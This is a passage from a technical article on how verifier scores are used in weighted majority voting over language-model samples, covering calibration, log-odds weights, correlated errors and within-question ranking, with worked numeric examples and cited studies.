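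### What does the sum of raw scores estimate?

Raw-score voting has a different justification, which Cheng and colleagues set out using importance weighting, a way of estimating averages under one distribution from samples drawn from another. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$. They define a new distribution that also favours high scores:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P(y)\,s(y)$$

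The aim is to find the most probable final answer under this new distribution. Because the samples come from the original distribution, each needs a weight of $P_{\text{new}}(y)/P(y)$. This ratio is $s(y)$ times a constant, so adding up the scores for each answer estimates its probability under the new distribution, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the winner.

For scores between 0 and 1, we can think of the new distribution as the result of keeping each sample with a probability equal to its score. On average, 2.1 of the three A samples and 1.8 of the two B samples would be kept. Raw-score voting picks the answer with the highest expected number of kept samples.

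This is a different question from which answer is most likely to be right. The filter counts agreement in proportion to the number of samples, however many wrong answers are possible, whereas in the theorem its strength depends on how often the model's mistakes coincide.

The importance-weighting argument also works for any positive score, so it doesn't determine which scale to use. Cheng and colleagues describe their self-verification score in two ways, as the normalized probability of a "correct" verdict and as the odds of that verdict. In the example, A wins by 2.1 to 1.8 if we add probabilities, but B wins by 18 to 7 if we add odds. Each winner is a valid estimate of the most probable answer under its own reweighted distribution. Choosing between them requires a further argument about what the scores mean.

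### Wrong answers are not equally likely

The theorem assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the right answer is the most common one whenever $q$ is above $1/m$. Majority voting would get every such question right with enough samples. For example, if $q$ is 0.3 and there are ten possible answers, each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.078.

Language models tend to repeat the same mistakes across samples, however. For example, a common algebra error may lead half of all samples to the same wrong number while 30 percent reach the right one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when the most common answer is wrong, the accuracy of majority voting on that question falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

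In the formula, $\log(m-1)$ reflects how unlikely a wrong sample is to land on one particular wrong answer. With ten possible answers and evenly spread mistakes, the chance is one in nine. If answer A is a trap that attracts half of all mistakes, this term should be only $\log 2$, or 0.69, for each vote for A. A's total in the example then falls from 9.13 to 4.62. If B remains an ordinary mistake with a chance of one in nine, it keeps its total of 8.79 and wins. But we usually can't tell which popular answers are traps without knowing the right answer.

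Ai and colleagues try to avoid the assumption by randomly relabelling the options for each question, which makes a voter's wrong answers equally likely to carry any label. But if two voters favour the same wrong option, it gets the same new label for both, so they still agree. The relabelling therefore turns uneven mistakes into correlated ones, which break the independence assumption instead. Their paper extends its results to voters who are not independent, but the simple weight above depends on independence.

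$q$ can't describe this clustering. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) finds that knowing only which samples were correct narrows the accuracy of majority voting to wide intervals. Also knowing the number of answer options and invalid outputs more than halves the width of those intervals, and counting how often each answer appears gives the exact accuracy for the stored samples.

The same clustering can look like a failure of independence between samples. Each run on a fixed question is a separate random draw, so the runs are independent in that sense. But they share the model's tendency to get that question right or wrong, and when researchers pool questions, this tendency appears as correlation. Shu measured a correlation of 0.66 between errors in panels of seven GPT-4o-mini samples on 190 of the harder MATH problems. One formula for the effective number of independent votes, which Shu takes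 from earlier work, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.66$, seven samples count as about 1.4 independent votes, and adding more never raises the total above about 1.5. In Shu's experiment, a majority vote over 17 samples was right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for a single sample. Some of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, so discounting every vote on every question by the same factor would be a mistake.

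### When several scores repeat the same evidence

Verifier scores can also be redundant, which is a more direct problem for adding log-odds. Suppose a verifier's score depends only on the final answer, not the reasoning. Three samples that give the same answer then get the same score, say 0.8, and the second and third scores add no information.

To isolate the effect, suppose there are two possible answers and the model is right half the time, so agreement between samples is no evidence by itself. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of four to one. Adding the log-odds of three such scores gives odds of 64 to one, or a probability of 0.985, but the scores support a probability of only 0.8.

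Two standard methods for combining forecasts treat such repetition differently. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling is equivalent to adding their log-odds (Wang, 2026, *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*). Averaging three copies of 0.8 gives 0.8, which is right if they repeat one piece of evidence. Adding their log-odds gives 0.985, which is right if they are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

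Double-counting can change which answer wins, as well as cause overconfidence, because it inflates the totals of larger groups more than those of smaller ones. Suppose that, for the same two-answer question, five samples give A with scores of 0.7 each and one gives B with a score of 0.95. Adding the log-odds of every sample makes A win by 4.24 to 2.94. If the score depends only on the answer, each answer's log-odds should count once, and B wins by 2.94 to 0.85. Raw-score voting makes the same error, picking A by 3.5 to 0.95.

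For such a verifier, the group's total should be

$$\log\frac{f_1(s_a)}{f_0(s_a)} + n_a\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

where $s_a$ is the score for answer $a$, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ now describe the scores of right and wrong answers. The score counts once, while the samples still count separately. Most verifiers also judge the reasoning, so their scores probably fall somewhere between full repetition and independence. The theorem has no term for that overlap.

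Asking a verifier to check one solution repeatedly causes a similar problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that when a solution must pass a series of checks, each pass adds less than the one before to the log-odds that it is correct, because the errors that survive are those the verifier tends to miss. If a solution starts with an even chance of being right, and all correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones always pass, no number of checks can raise its probability of being right above 91 percent. The analysis covers successive checks rather than votes, but treating the judgements as independent would overstate the evidence in both cases. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) adds up log-odds from repeated judgements, but calls the sum a heuristic because the judgements may be dependent.

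*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold. But across 39 datasets labelled by people, methods that model each annotator's reliability were overconfident, while the winning answer's share of a simple majority vote was underconfident. When language models labelled one text-comprehension dataset, a standard reliability-based method had a calibration error of 8.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the vote share. Shared errors would produce this overconfidence, though poor estimates of each annotator's accuracy could also contribute.

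A verifier may also be less reliable on the questions where its scores can change the result. On a set of coding problems, Shu found that GPT-4.1-mini judged correctness with 87 percent accuracy overall, but only 36 percent when a seven-sample panel was one vote from changing its decision. There were only 14 such cases, so the second figure is rough. In a mathematics experiment with a stronger verifier, accuracy was 86 percent both overall and on close votes. A log-likelihood ratio measured on a whole benchmark can therefore be wrong for close votes, although the theorem assumes it still applies.

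Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing dependent voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc a log-odds weight based on its accuracy. If a verifier scores only the final answer, all its scores for one answer would form a bloc and count once. This method works when there is little dependence between blocs, but for some kinds of dependence no weighted vote is the best rule. In one of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. A simple majority is right 64 percent of the time. Following the majority on split votes but choosing the opposite of a unanimous vote raises this to 68 percent, because the three voters can agree only when they are all wrong.

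## How does each kind of miscalibration move the chosen answer?

The log-odds weight is accurate only if the probability used to compute it is accurate. A weighted vote depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Best-of-N uses only the order, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know*, although *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) lists it among the methods that treat scores as probabilities of success.

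### How far off are real scores?

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open PRM at the time, on solutions from six language models. They cut each solution off after every step, had the model that wrote it finish it several times, and compared the PRM's score at that point with the share of completions that were correct. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.098 to 0.279 across the six models. On harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, it ranged from 0.236 to 0.508.

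Scores that were too high accounted for 71 to 92 percent of the mean squared error on MATH500 and at least 96 percent on AIME. Park and colleagues report that overestimation is worse for weaker models. That fits MATH500, where the weakest model had the largest calibration error, but on AIME the weakest model had the smallest.

They also used the PRM's score for the bare question, before any solution existed, to decide how many samples to draw. They aimed for a 99 percent chance of at least one correct sample and set a limit of 64 samples. On MATH500, the method drew about 1.04 samples per question for each of the six models, so the PRM must have scored nearly every question at 0.99 or higher. The weakest model answered 23 percent of those questions correctly with a single sample.

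Part of the gap may come from what the scores measure. This PRM's training labels combined sampled completions with judgements of whether each step was correct. A weak model can write a correct first step and still fail later, so a high score can be accurate for that step but overstate the chance of a correct final answer.

A PRM also doesn't know which model will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score $s$ accordingly:

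$$s - q_{\text{now}} = (s - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{now}})$$

Here $q_{\text{train}}$ is the chance of success for the model that produced the PRM's training labels, and $q_{\text{now}}$ is the chance for the model in use. If the PRM gives a score of 0.8 when $q_{\text{train}}$ is 0.7 and $q_{\text{now}}$ is 0.4, the score is 0.4 too high. Of that error, 0.1 comes from the PRM failing to learn the labels and 0.3 comes from switching to a weaker model.

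On four benchmarks of questions about images, Qiao and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.148 to 0.321 for a standard PRM. Overestimates made up 93 percent of the average squared error. Both groups measured mostly unfinished solutions, whereas a vote uses one score for each finished solution, so their results are better evidence of the direction of the error than of the exact correction a vote needs.

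### Scores that bunch together

Overestimation can push scores closer together near 1. In the earlier example, B's two samples at 0.8 beat A's three at 0.5 in a raw-score vote. If those scores are accurate but a verifier overestimates them as 0.95 for B and 0.8 for A, A wins by 2.4 to 1.9. Each of B's samples then scores only 1.19 times as much as each of A's, too little to overcome A's extra sample.

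Scores can also bunch in the middle. In this example, A wins if the verifier shrinks every score's distance from 0.6 by more than about 14 percent. As the scores get closer together, their ratios approach 1, and raw-score voting behaves more like majority voting.

Log-odds weights respond differently because the log-odds scale stretches near 1. With scores of 0.8 and 0.95 and two possible answers, B still wins, by 5.89 to 4.16. But bunching can affect this vote too, and the direction depends on where the scores gather:

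- With scores of 0.59 for A and 0.62 for B, all the weights are positive and nearly equal. A wins by 1.09 to 0.98 because it has more samples.
- With scores of 0.38 and 0.41, all the weights are negative. B wins by −0.73 to −1.47 because it has fewer samples.

Bunched scores can be well calibrated. Park and colleagues note that standard training pushes a PRM's scores towards roughly the average outcome for the cases it can't tell apart. If the verifier can't distinguish the samples, similar scores are accurate, and it makes sense to choose the answer by vote count. Bunching wastes information only when small gaps between scores reflect large differences in the chance of being right.

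### Overconfidence as stretched log-odds

An overconfident verifier may make scores too extreme in both directions. A simple model of this multiplies every log-odds by the same factor $k$, which changes a score $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $k = 2$, the scores change as follows:

| Original score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling the log-odds | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.988 |

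Suppose answer A has three samples scored 0.5 and answer B has two scored 0.7. Raw-score voting picks A by 1.5 to 1.4. Doubling the log-odds leaves A's scores at 0.5 but raises B's to 0.845, so B wins by 1.69 to 1.5.

Overconfidence can also favour the larger group. Suppose A has five samples at 0.75 and B has four at 0.95. B wins by 3.80 to 3.75. Doubling the log-odds raises the scores to 0.9 and 0.997, so A wins by 4.50 to 3.99. A gains more because B's scores were already close to the maximum of 1.

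For $k = 2$, stretching widens the ratios between scores below about 0.71 and narrows the ratios between scores above it. A larger $k$ moves this turning point closer to 0.5. An overconfident verifier therefore has more influence on a raw-score vote when all the samples score low, and less when they all score high.

A vote that adds up pure log-odds avoids this distortion, because multiplying every weight by the same positive factor can't change the winner. In the first example, A's total is zero and B's is 1.69. Doubling the weights raises B's total to 3.39 and leaves A's at zero, so B still wins.

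The immunity disappears when the weight includes a fixed term, such as $\log(m-1)$ for $m$ possible answers. In the earlier example with ten possible answers, three samples at 0.7 narrowly beat two at 0.9. Doubling the log-odds but leaving $\log 9$ unchanged makes the two samples win by 13.18 to 11.68. Doubling $\log 9$ as well would have kept the original winner. A fixed term fitted to the overconfident scores can therefore compensate for the distortion, but one taken from theory can't.

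Training labels are one possible source of overconfidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticizes the standard practice of treating the share of successful completions as an exact label. With eight completions per step, a step with a true success rate of 0.5 gets a label of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29 percent of the time. These errors average out over enough training examples, but a PRM that fits individual labels too closely will learn scores that are too extreme.

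### Small errors near 0 and 1

Log-odds weights are most sensitive to miscalibration when scores are near 0 or 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one sample gives B with a score of 0.999 while three give A with scores of 0.9. B wins by 6.91 to 6.59. If samples scored 0.999 are right only 95 percent of the time, B's weight should be 2.94, less than half of A's total, so A should win.

This error barely affects raw-score voting. B's total would fall from 0.999 to 0.95, and A would win with 2.7 either way. But on the log-odds scale, each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the weight, so scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 have weights of 4.60, 6.91 and 9.21.

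Ordinary calibration checks can miss overconfidence in a verifier's highest scores. If 5 percent of its samples score 0.999 and 95 percent of those are right, the gap adds only about 0.002 to the expected calibration error.

Scores that are wrongly close to zero can similarly make a correct answer lose. If a correct answer has three samples at 0.9 and a fourth at 0.001, its log-odds total is −0.32. A single sample at 0.55 for another answer would win with a total of 0.20. A score of exactly 0 or 1 would have an infinite weight, and rounding alone can produce such a score. In bfloat16, a number format common in machine learning, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1.

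Clipping limits this damage by raising very low scores to a floor and lowering very high scores to a ceiling before taking log-odds. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, no weight exceeds 2.94 in magnitude. In the first example, the three samples at 0.9 now beat the one at 0.999 by 6.59 to 2.94. In the second, the correct answer now wins, with its total rising from −0.32 to 3.65.

The ceiling should depend on how much labelled data supports it. If 200 independent labelled samples score above 0.99 and all of them are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That justifies a ceiling of about 0.985, or a weight of 4.18. Samples for the same question tend to share errors, so 200 samples from ten questions would justify much less confidence.

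Clipping also discards information when extreme scores are accurate. If samples scored 0.999 are right 999 times in 1,000, B should have won the first example, and clipping scores at 0.95 makes the wrong answer win.

### When one sample outweighs the rest

Raw weights can also let one sample dominate, as in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues where a vote weighted by powered text probabilities collapsed. On the same 500 problems, a majority vote was right 69.8 percent of the time. The group then had Qwen3-1.7B, without instruction tuning, check each solution, and weighted the votes by its verdict scores. Accuracy rose to between 75.0 and 75.8 percent, depending on the wording of the prompt, a gain of 26 to 30 problems.

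The collapse happened partly because the powered probabilities had a large range, which let one solution dominate the vote. They also ranked the untuned model's solutions poorly, so the dominant solution was often wrong. The same score ranked solutions from the instruction-tuned version much better, and Cheng and colleagues saw the worst failure only on the untuned version.

A score can be more useful as a vote weight than it is for best-of-N. If all the scores are equal, for example, best-of-N has to choose at random, while the vote still benefits from agreement between samples. When one sample dominates, however, the score is no more useful as a vote weight than it is for best-of-N.

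The results for verdict scores show how stable a vote can be when no sample dominates it. One change to the checking prompt added a countdown from 50, to give the model more computation before its verdict. In one comparison, this changed the accuracy of the untuned version's top-ranked solution by about nine points. In the vote, that version's accuracy varied by no more than 0.8 points across all the prompt variants.

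Weighting votes by the instruction-tuned version's verdict scores gave 87.0 to 87.8 percent accuracy, but it's hard to say how much of that came from the weights. According to an appendix, both versions scored the same pool of solutions, with a baseline of 69.8 percent. But according to the main text, each version wrote and scored its own solutions, and a single solution from the instruction-tuned version was right 80.1 percent of the time. If the 87 percent figure comes from that version's own solutions, 69.8 percent isn't a fair baseline. The untuned version's result is safer evidence, though it comes from one small model and one benchmark.

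### Shifts that affect a whole question

A verifier can be too generous or too harsh on every sample for one question. Suppose A has three samples at 0.9 and B has two at 0.95, and the verifier halves all five scores because the question looks hard:

| Rule | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-score voting | A, 2.70 to 1.90 | A, 1.35 to 0.95 |
| Score minus an offset of 0.5 | A, 1.20 to 0.90 | B, −0.05 to −0.15 |
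| Log-odds, two possible answers | A, 6.59 to 5.89 | B, −0.20 to −0.60 |

Halving the scores doesn't change their ratios, so A still wins the raw-score vote. But the halved scores are all below 0.5, so under the other two rules each sample counts against its answer. B's total is less negative because it has fewer samples.

The errors researchers have measured mostly go the other way, with scores too high on hard questions. Under a rule with an offset, such errors can make a large group win when it should have lost. Suppose five samples for A each have a 0.4 chance of being right and two for B each have a 0.6 chance. With accurate scores and an offset of 0.5, B wins by 0.2 to −0.5. If the verifier scores all seven samples 0.3 too high, A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. With log-odds weights, B would still win, but only by 4.39 to 4.24.

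The right offset can depend on the generator as well as the question. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* found that the shape of the best weighting function varied widely from one pairing of language model and PRM to another. Replacing the generator with a weaker one can therefore make a fitted offset too low, even if the PRM hasn't changed.

Ranking quality and calibration error are poor guides to where the offset should be. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on translations of word problems into formal logic. The process and outcome reward models had similar ranking quality (0.756 and 0.762) and similar calibration error (0.119 and 0.132). Yet the process reward model scored only 15.8 percent of the faulty translations below 0.5, compared with 58.5 percent for the outcome reward model. With an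 offset of 0.5, about 84 percent of the faulty translations would have counted in favour of their answers under the process reward model. This wasn't a voting experiment, but it shows why an offset of 0.5 can be reasonable for one verifier and poor for another.

An offset also requires a given score to mean the same thing on different questions. Cheng and colleagues tested this by pooling solutions to all their problems and measuring the rank correlation between score and correctness. A score can do badly on this test even if it ranks the solutions to each question well. For the untuned model's verdict scores with the countdown, the correlation was 0.51 overall and 0.275 on problems where fewer than half the solutions were correct. For the powered text probabilities, the corresponding correlations were 0.338 and 0.111, partly because longer solutions have lower probabilities whether or not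 they are right.

Applying one correction to every score can't remove errors that differ between questions. Park and colleagues say this is why standard recalibration methods typically failed on AIME.

### Bias towards one wrong answer

The hardest error to correct occurs when a verifier scores a particular wrong answer above the right one, perhaps because the reasoning behind it looks convincing. Suppose three samples give the wrong answer A with scores of 0.9 and three give the right answer B with scores of 0.6. Any change that doesn't reverse the order of the scores leaves each A sample with at least as much weight as each B sample. Since the groups are the same size, stretching the scores, clipping them or subtracting an offset can at best produce a tie.

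If the correct answer, B, has more samples than A, making the weights nearly equal can make it win. For example, if B has four samples scored 0.6 and A has three scored 0.9, raw-score voting picks A by 2.7 to 2.4, while majority voting picks B. But this works only by ignoring the verifier's scores, so it also removes their benefit on questions where the verifier is right and the majority is wrong.

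Good overall calibration doesn't rule out such a bias. A verifier might give 0.9 to all ten samples on each of ten questions. On nine questions every sample is right, and on the tenth every sample makes the same mistake. Ninety percent of the samples are right, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated across the ten questions, but on the tenth it gives 0.9 to answers that are all wrong. If the model occasionally found the correct answer to that question and the verifier scored it 0.6, drawing more samples would increase the wrong answer's lead.

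PRMs appear to make this kind of error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and calls this "overcredit bias". The paper attributes the bias partly to the training data, in which correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones because even a failed solution may contain many correct steps before its first mistake.

That imbalance is probably the easier part of the problem to fix. If correct steps outnumber incorrect ones by four to one in training but the two are equally common in use, an otherwise ideal PRM will give log-odds that are too high by $\log 4$, or 1.39, for every step. Subtracting 1.39 corrects them all. But a PRM that scores plausible reasoning as if it were correct can give a wrong step and a right one the same score. Separating them requires information beyond that score, such as the solution itself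 or the output of a verifier that makes different errors.

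## Does a better-calibrated verifier make a better voter?

A verifier can be perfectly calibrated across a benchmark and still not help choose between the samples for any one question. Taubenfeld and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95 percent of the time and hard ones 5 percent of the time. The verifier gives every sample for an easy question a score of 0.95 and every sample for a hard one a score of 0.05. These scores match the model's accuracy exactly, so the expected calibration error is zero. But all the samples for a question have the same score, so raw-score voting and softmax voting always pick the same answer as majority voting.

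The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the verifier in the thought experiment gets 0.0475 if half the questions are easy. A verifier that scores every sample 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. The difference is called resolution, which measures how much the share of correct samples varies from one score to another. Here all the resolution comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a vote.

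Resolution makes the Brier score more informative than calibration error alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose calibration errors, between 0.036 and 0.043, were too close to tell apart. Yet the signal based on agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence.

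Ranking quality has the same problem if it pools samples from different questions. In the thought experiment it is 0.95 across the pool but 0.5, the chance level, within each question. The poor ranking within questions barely affects the pooled figure because most pairs of samples come from different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for five reasoning models on two mathematics contests and a science benchmark. The score was the gap in log-probability between the model's most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the response. On average, 99 percent of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect response came from different questions. Ranking quality was 0.799 for the pooled samples but 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

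Log-odds weights are an exception to the claim that equal scores can't change a vote. On a hard question with two possible answers, every sample in the thought experiment weighs −2.94, so the answer with fewer samples wins. That is the right choice if the model has a 5 percent chance of answering that question correctly. If 5 percent is only an average over many hard questions, the rule will reject correct majorities on the questions the model can answer.

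### Measuring ranking within a question

Taubenfeld and colleagues propose within-question discrimination, or WQD, to measure what a vote needs. For each question $q$, let $C_q$ be the correct samples and $W_q$ the incorrect ones. WQD is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct sample scores higher:

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{i\in C_q}\sum_{j\in W_q} [\,s_i > s_j\,]}{\sum_q |C_q|\,|W_q|}$$

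The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A question whose samples are all correct or all incorrect has no such pairs, so it doesn't affect the result. Evenly split questions count most. With 30 samples, a question with 15 correct samples contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one correct sample contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the figure for each question and take the unweighted mean. They also give ties half credit, whereas the formula above gives none.

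A verifier can have a high WQD without changing the outcome of any vote. Suppose each sample's score is the share of samples that gave the same answer. If six of ten samples are correct and the other four agree on a wrong answer, the correct ones score 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.4. The ranking is perfect, but the correct answer already wins the unweighted vote. When the majority is wrong, these scores rank every pair the wrong way round. WQD will still be high on a benchmark where the majority is usually right, although the weighted vote never differs from the unweighted one.

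### Four scores for the same samples

To find out which measure predicts success in voting, Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 30 solutions to each of roughly 17,000 questions from nine open Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

The scores were the model's own judgements of its solutions, not those of a trained verifier. The group compared four:

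- Response probability is the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to its own text.
- Verbal Binary is a 0 or 1 that the model writes when asked to rate its confidence.
- Verbal 0–100 is a rating on a longer scale.
- P(True) uses the same prompt as Verbal Binary, but the score is the probability that the model assigns to writing "1".

Each score went into a softmax vote. The group chose one temperature for each combination of model and score, using a held-out 10 percent of the data from all four benchmarks. They then drew 500 smaller sets of samples for each question and compared the weighted vote with majority voting. With P(True), ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, or 46 percent fewer samples. If majority voting couldn't match the weighted vote even with 30 samples, they counted it as needing 31, which understates the reduction. The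 accuracy gain with ten samples was smaller, a relative 1.1 percent, which would raise an accuracy of 70 percent to about 70.8 percent.

| Score | Samples saved | WQD | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Verbal 0–100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Verbal Binary | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

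The savings are for ten samples. The calibration errors and Brier scores come from scores the group first recalibrated with a separately fitted temperature.

Verbal Binary had the lowest calibration error and saved the fewest samples. It uses the same prompt as P(True), so it is roughly P(True) rounded to 0 or 1. Its calibration error was a sixth of P(True)'s, but it saved 10 percent of the samples, compared with 46 percent for P(True). A score with two values is easy to calibrate because only two frequencies have to match, but many samples for the same question will get the same score.

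However, good calibration didn't in itself make scores worse for voting. P(True), the best score for voting, came second on both calibration error and the Brier score. The results show that these two measures poorly predict how well a score works for voting, not that badly calibrated scores are better.

WQD ranked the four scores in the right order, but four scores are weak evidence that it is predictive. An unrelated measure would match the order by chance one time in 24, and the middle two scores nearly tied, at 30 and 31 percent. On MMLU-Pro alone, Verbal 0–100 saved 32 percent, more than the 23 percent saved by response probability.

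WQD does not predict how much voting will save from one benchmark to another either. P(True) had a higher average WQD on MATH (64 percent) than on Big-Bench-Hard (57 percent), yet it saved a smaller share of the samples on MATH (34 percent, compared with 47 percent). The saving also depends on how the votes split and how quickly majority voting improves with more samples. WQD is better suited to comparing scores for the same set of samples.

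Zhou and colleagues' results give some further support for the link between WQD and voting. They tested a rank-based vote, which ignores score sizes, with 256 responses per question. For the three models with within-question ranking quality of about 0.65 or more, the rank-based vote beat majority voting by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. For the other two models, whose ranking quality was 0.57 and 0.53, the differences were 0.1 and −0.2 points. One of those two was already right 91 percent of the time, so it had less room to improve.

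### The same ranking can save 30 percent or nothing

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested votes that used the same scores in different ways. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it leaves WQD unchanged. The savings changed a great deal:

| Score | WQD | Raw scores | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal 0–100 | 56.1% | 20% | −1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 24% | 23% | 31% |
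| P(True) | 62.3% | 32% | 30% | 46% |

P(True) scores for a question tend to be close together, so the vote needed a low temperature. For ratings out of 100, even a temperature of 1 was too low.

Best-of-N, which picks the sample with the highest P(True) score, did much worse than voting. With ten samples, it was only as accurate as a majority vote over 5.4 samples. A score that ranks 62 percent of pairs correctly is too unreliable to choose a sample on its own, but it can still improve a vote. Much of the improvement came from close votes. Using the weights only when majority voting ended in a tie reduced the number of samples needed by 28 percent.

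For Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the probability that the higher-scoring sample in a pair was the correct one also rose almost steadily with the gap between the two scores. This result covers only one model on one benchmark, where the WQD of 71.8 percent was among the highest in the study.

To see what affected the scores, two doctoral students read 90 solutions without knowing the scores or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as a missing calculation, in 67 percent of the solutions with low relative confidence and 33 percent of those with high relative confidence. This suggests that the scores reflected the quality of the reasoning and not only the difficulty of the question.

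### Does this apply to trained verifiers?

Xi, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a trained scorer (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, 2026). They used 10,000 trivia questions to fit a simple classifier to a model's internal activations just before the model answered. For Qwen3-14B on new questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA, the classifier's calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. But the classifier's ranking quality among answers to the same question was only 0.650, and 0.637 for a second model. Choosing the highest-scoring answer was about as accurate as majority voting.

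The group didn't test a weighted vote. P(True), which had a similar WQD, did badly at best-of-N but well as a vote weight. The classifier may be less useful as a weight, though, because within a question it ranked samples no better than the popularity of their answers did. It may mostly repeat information that the vote already counts.

Other scores barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option to the next best on 198 graduate-level science questions. Across all questions, 82 percent of correct samples and 76 percent of incorrect ones passed a fixed threshold. Between correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The result comes from one small model, and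 that part of the work had not been peer-reviewed.

Calibration and selection can also improve together. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that scores all the samples for a question together. It was better calibrated than verifiers that score one sample at a time, and better at best-of-N. With 64 samples per question from the AMC12 mathematics contest, it reached 58.7 percent accuracy, against 55.2 percent for the best alternative. Comparing samples gives the verifier new information, which can improve both its calibration and its ranking. However, weighted voting brought no consistent improvement in these tests.

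Recalibrating existing scores adds no new information about individual samples. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 191 examples, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.063 to 0.049, while Platt scaling, another standard correction, raised it to 0.078. Ranking quality was 0.804 for the original score and after either correction.

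### Three properties that a vote uses differently

Suppose a model gives the right answer, B, in 8 of 20 samples and the same wrong answer, A, in the other 12. Three verifiers score the samples, and a raw-score vote decides:

| Verifier | Scores | Calibrated on this question? | Ranking quality | Total for B | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 for every sample | Yes | 0.50 | 3.20 | 4.80 |
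| 2 | 0.51 if correct, 0.50 if not | No | 1.00 | 4.08 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 for ten samples, 7 of them correct; 0.1 for the rest, 1 of them correct | Yes | 0.81 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Only the third verifier makes the right answer win, although the second ranks the samples better.

The example of Verifier 1 shows that calibration within a question isn't enough to make a verifier a better voter. When scores are calibrated this way, their log-odds are the right basis for vote weights, but those weights may all be equal. Calibration within a question is also hard to check. If a question has ten samples scored 0.8 and the score is accurate, the observed share of correct samples will usually fall between 0.6 and 1.

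Verifier 2 ranks the samples correctly, but its scores are too close together. Best-of-N would choose B, and so would a vote that raised the scores to any power above about 20. Someone with labelled examples could therefore turn this verifier into a good voter. No such adjustment helps verifier 1, because its scores don't distinguish between samples.

Calibration across questions does not guarantee that a verifier will rank the responses to a single question well, or that the gaps between their scores will be useful. It helps more with judging how far to trust a final answer or deciding which questions should get more samples. Zhou and colleagues used scores from the first 1,000 tokens of each response to decide how many responses to draw, without requiring the scores to be calibrated probabilities. This cut generated tokens by 82 percent, while the accuracy of majority voting fell only from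 78.71 to 78.44 percent.

### A correction can help one rule and harm another

Work on combining several judges shows that the effect of adjusting scores depends on the rule that uses them. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) had panels of language models rate the same items. They changed superficial features of an item, such as its formatting or length, measured how the scores moved, and reduced the parts of the scores most sensitive to those changes. They call this "calibration", but it does not involve fitting probabilities.

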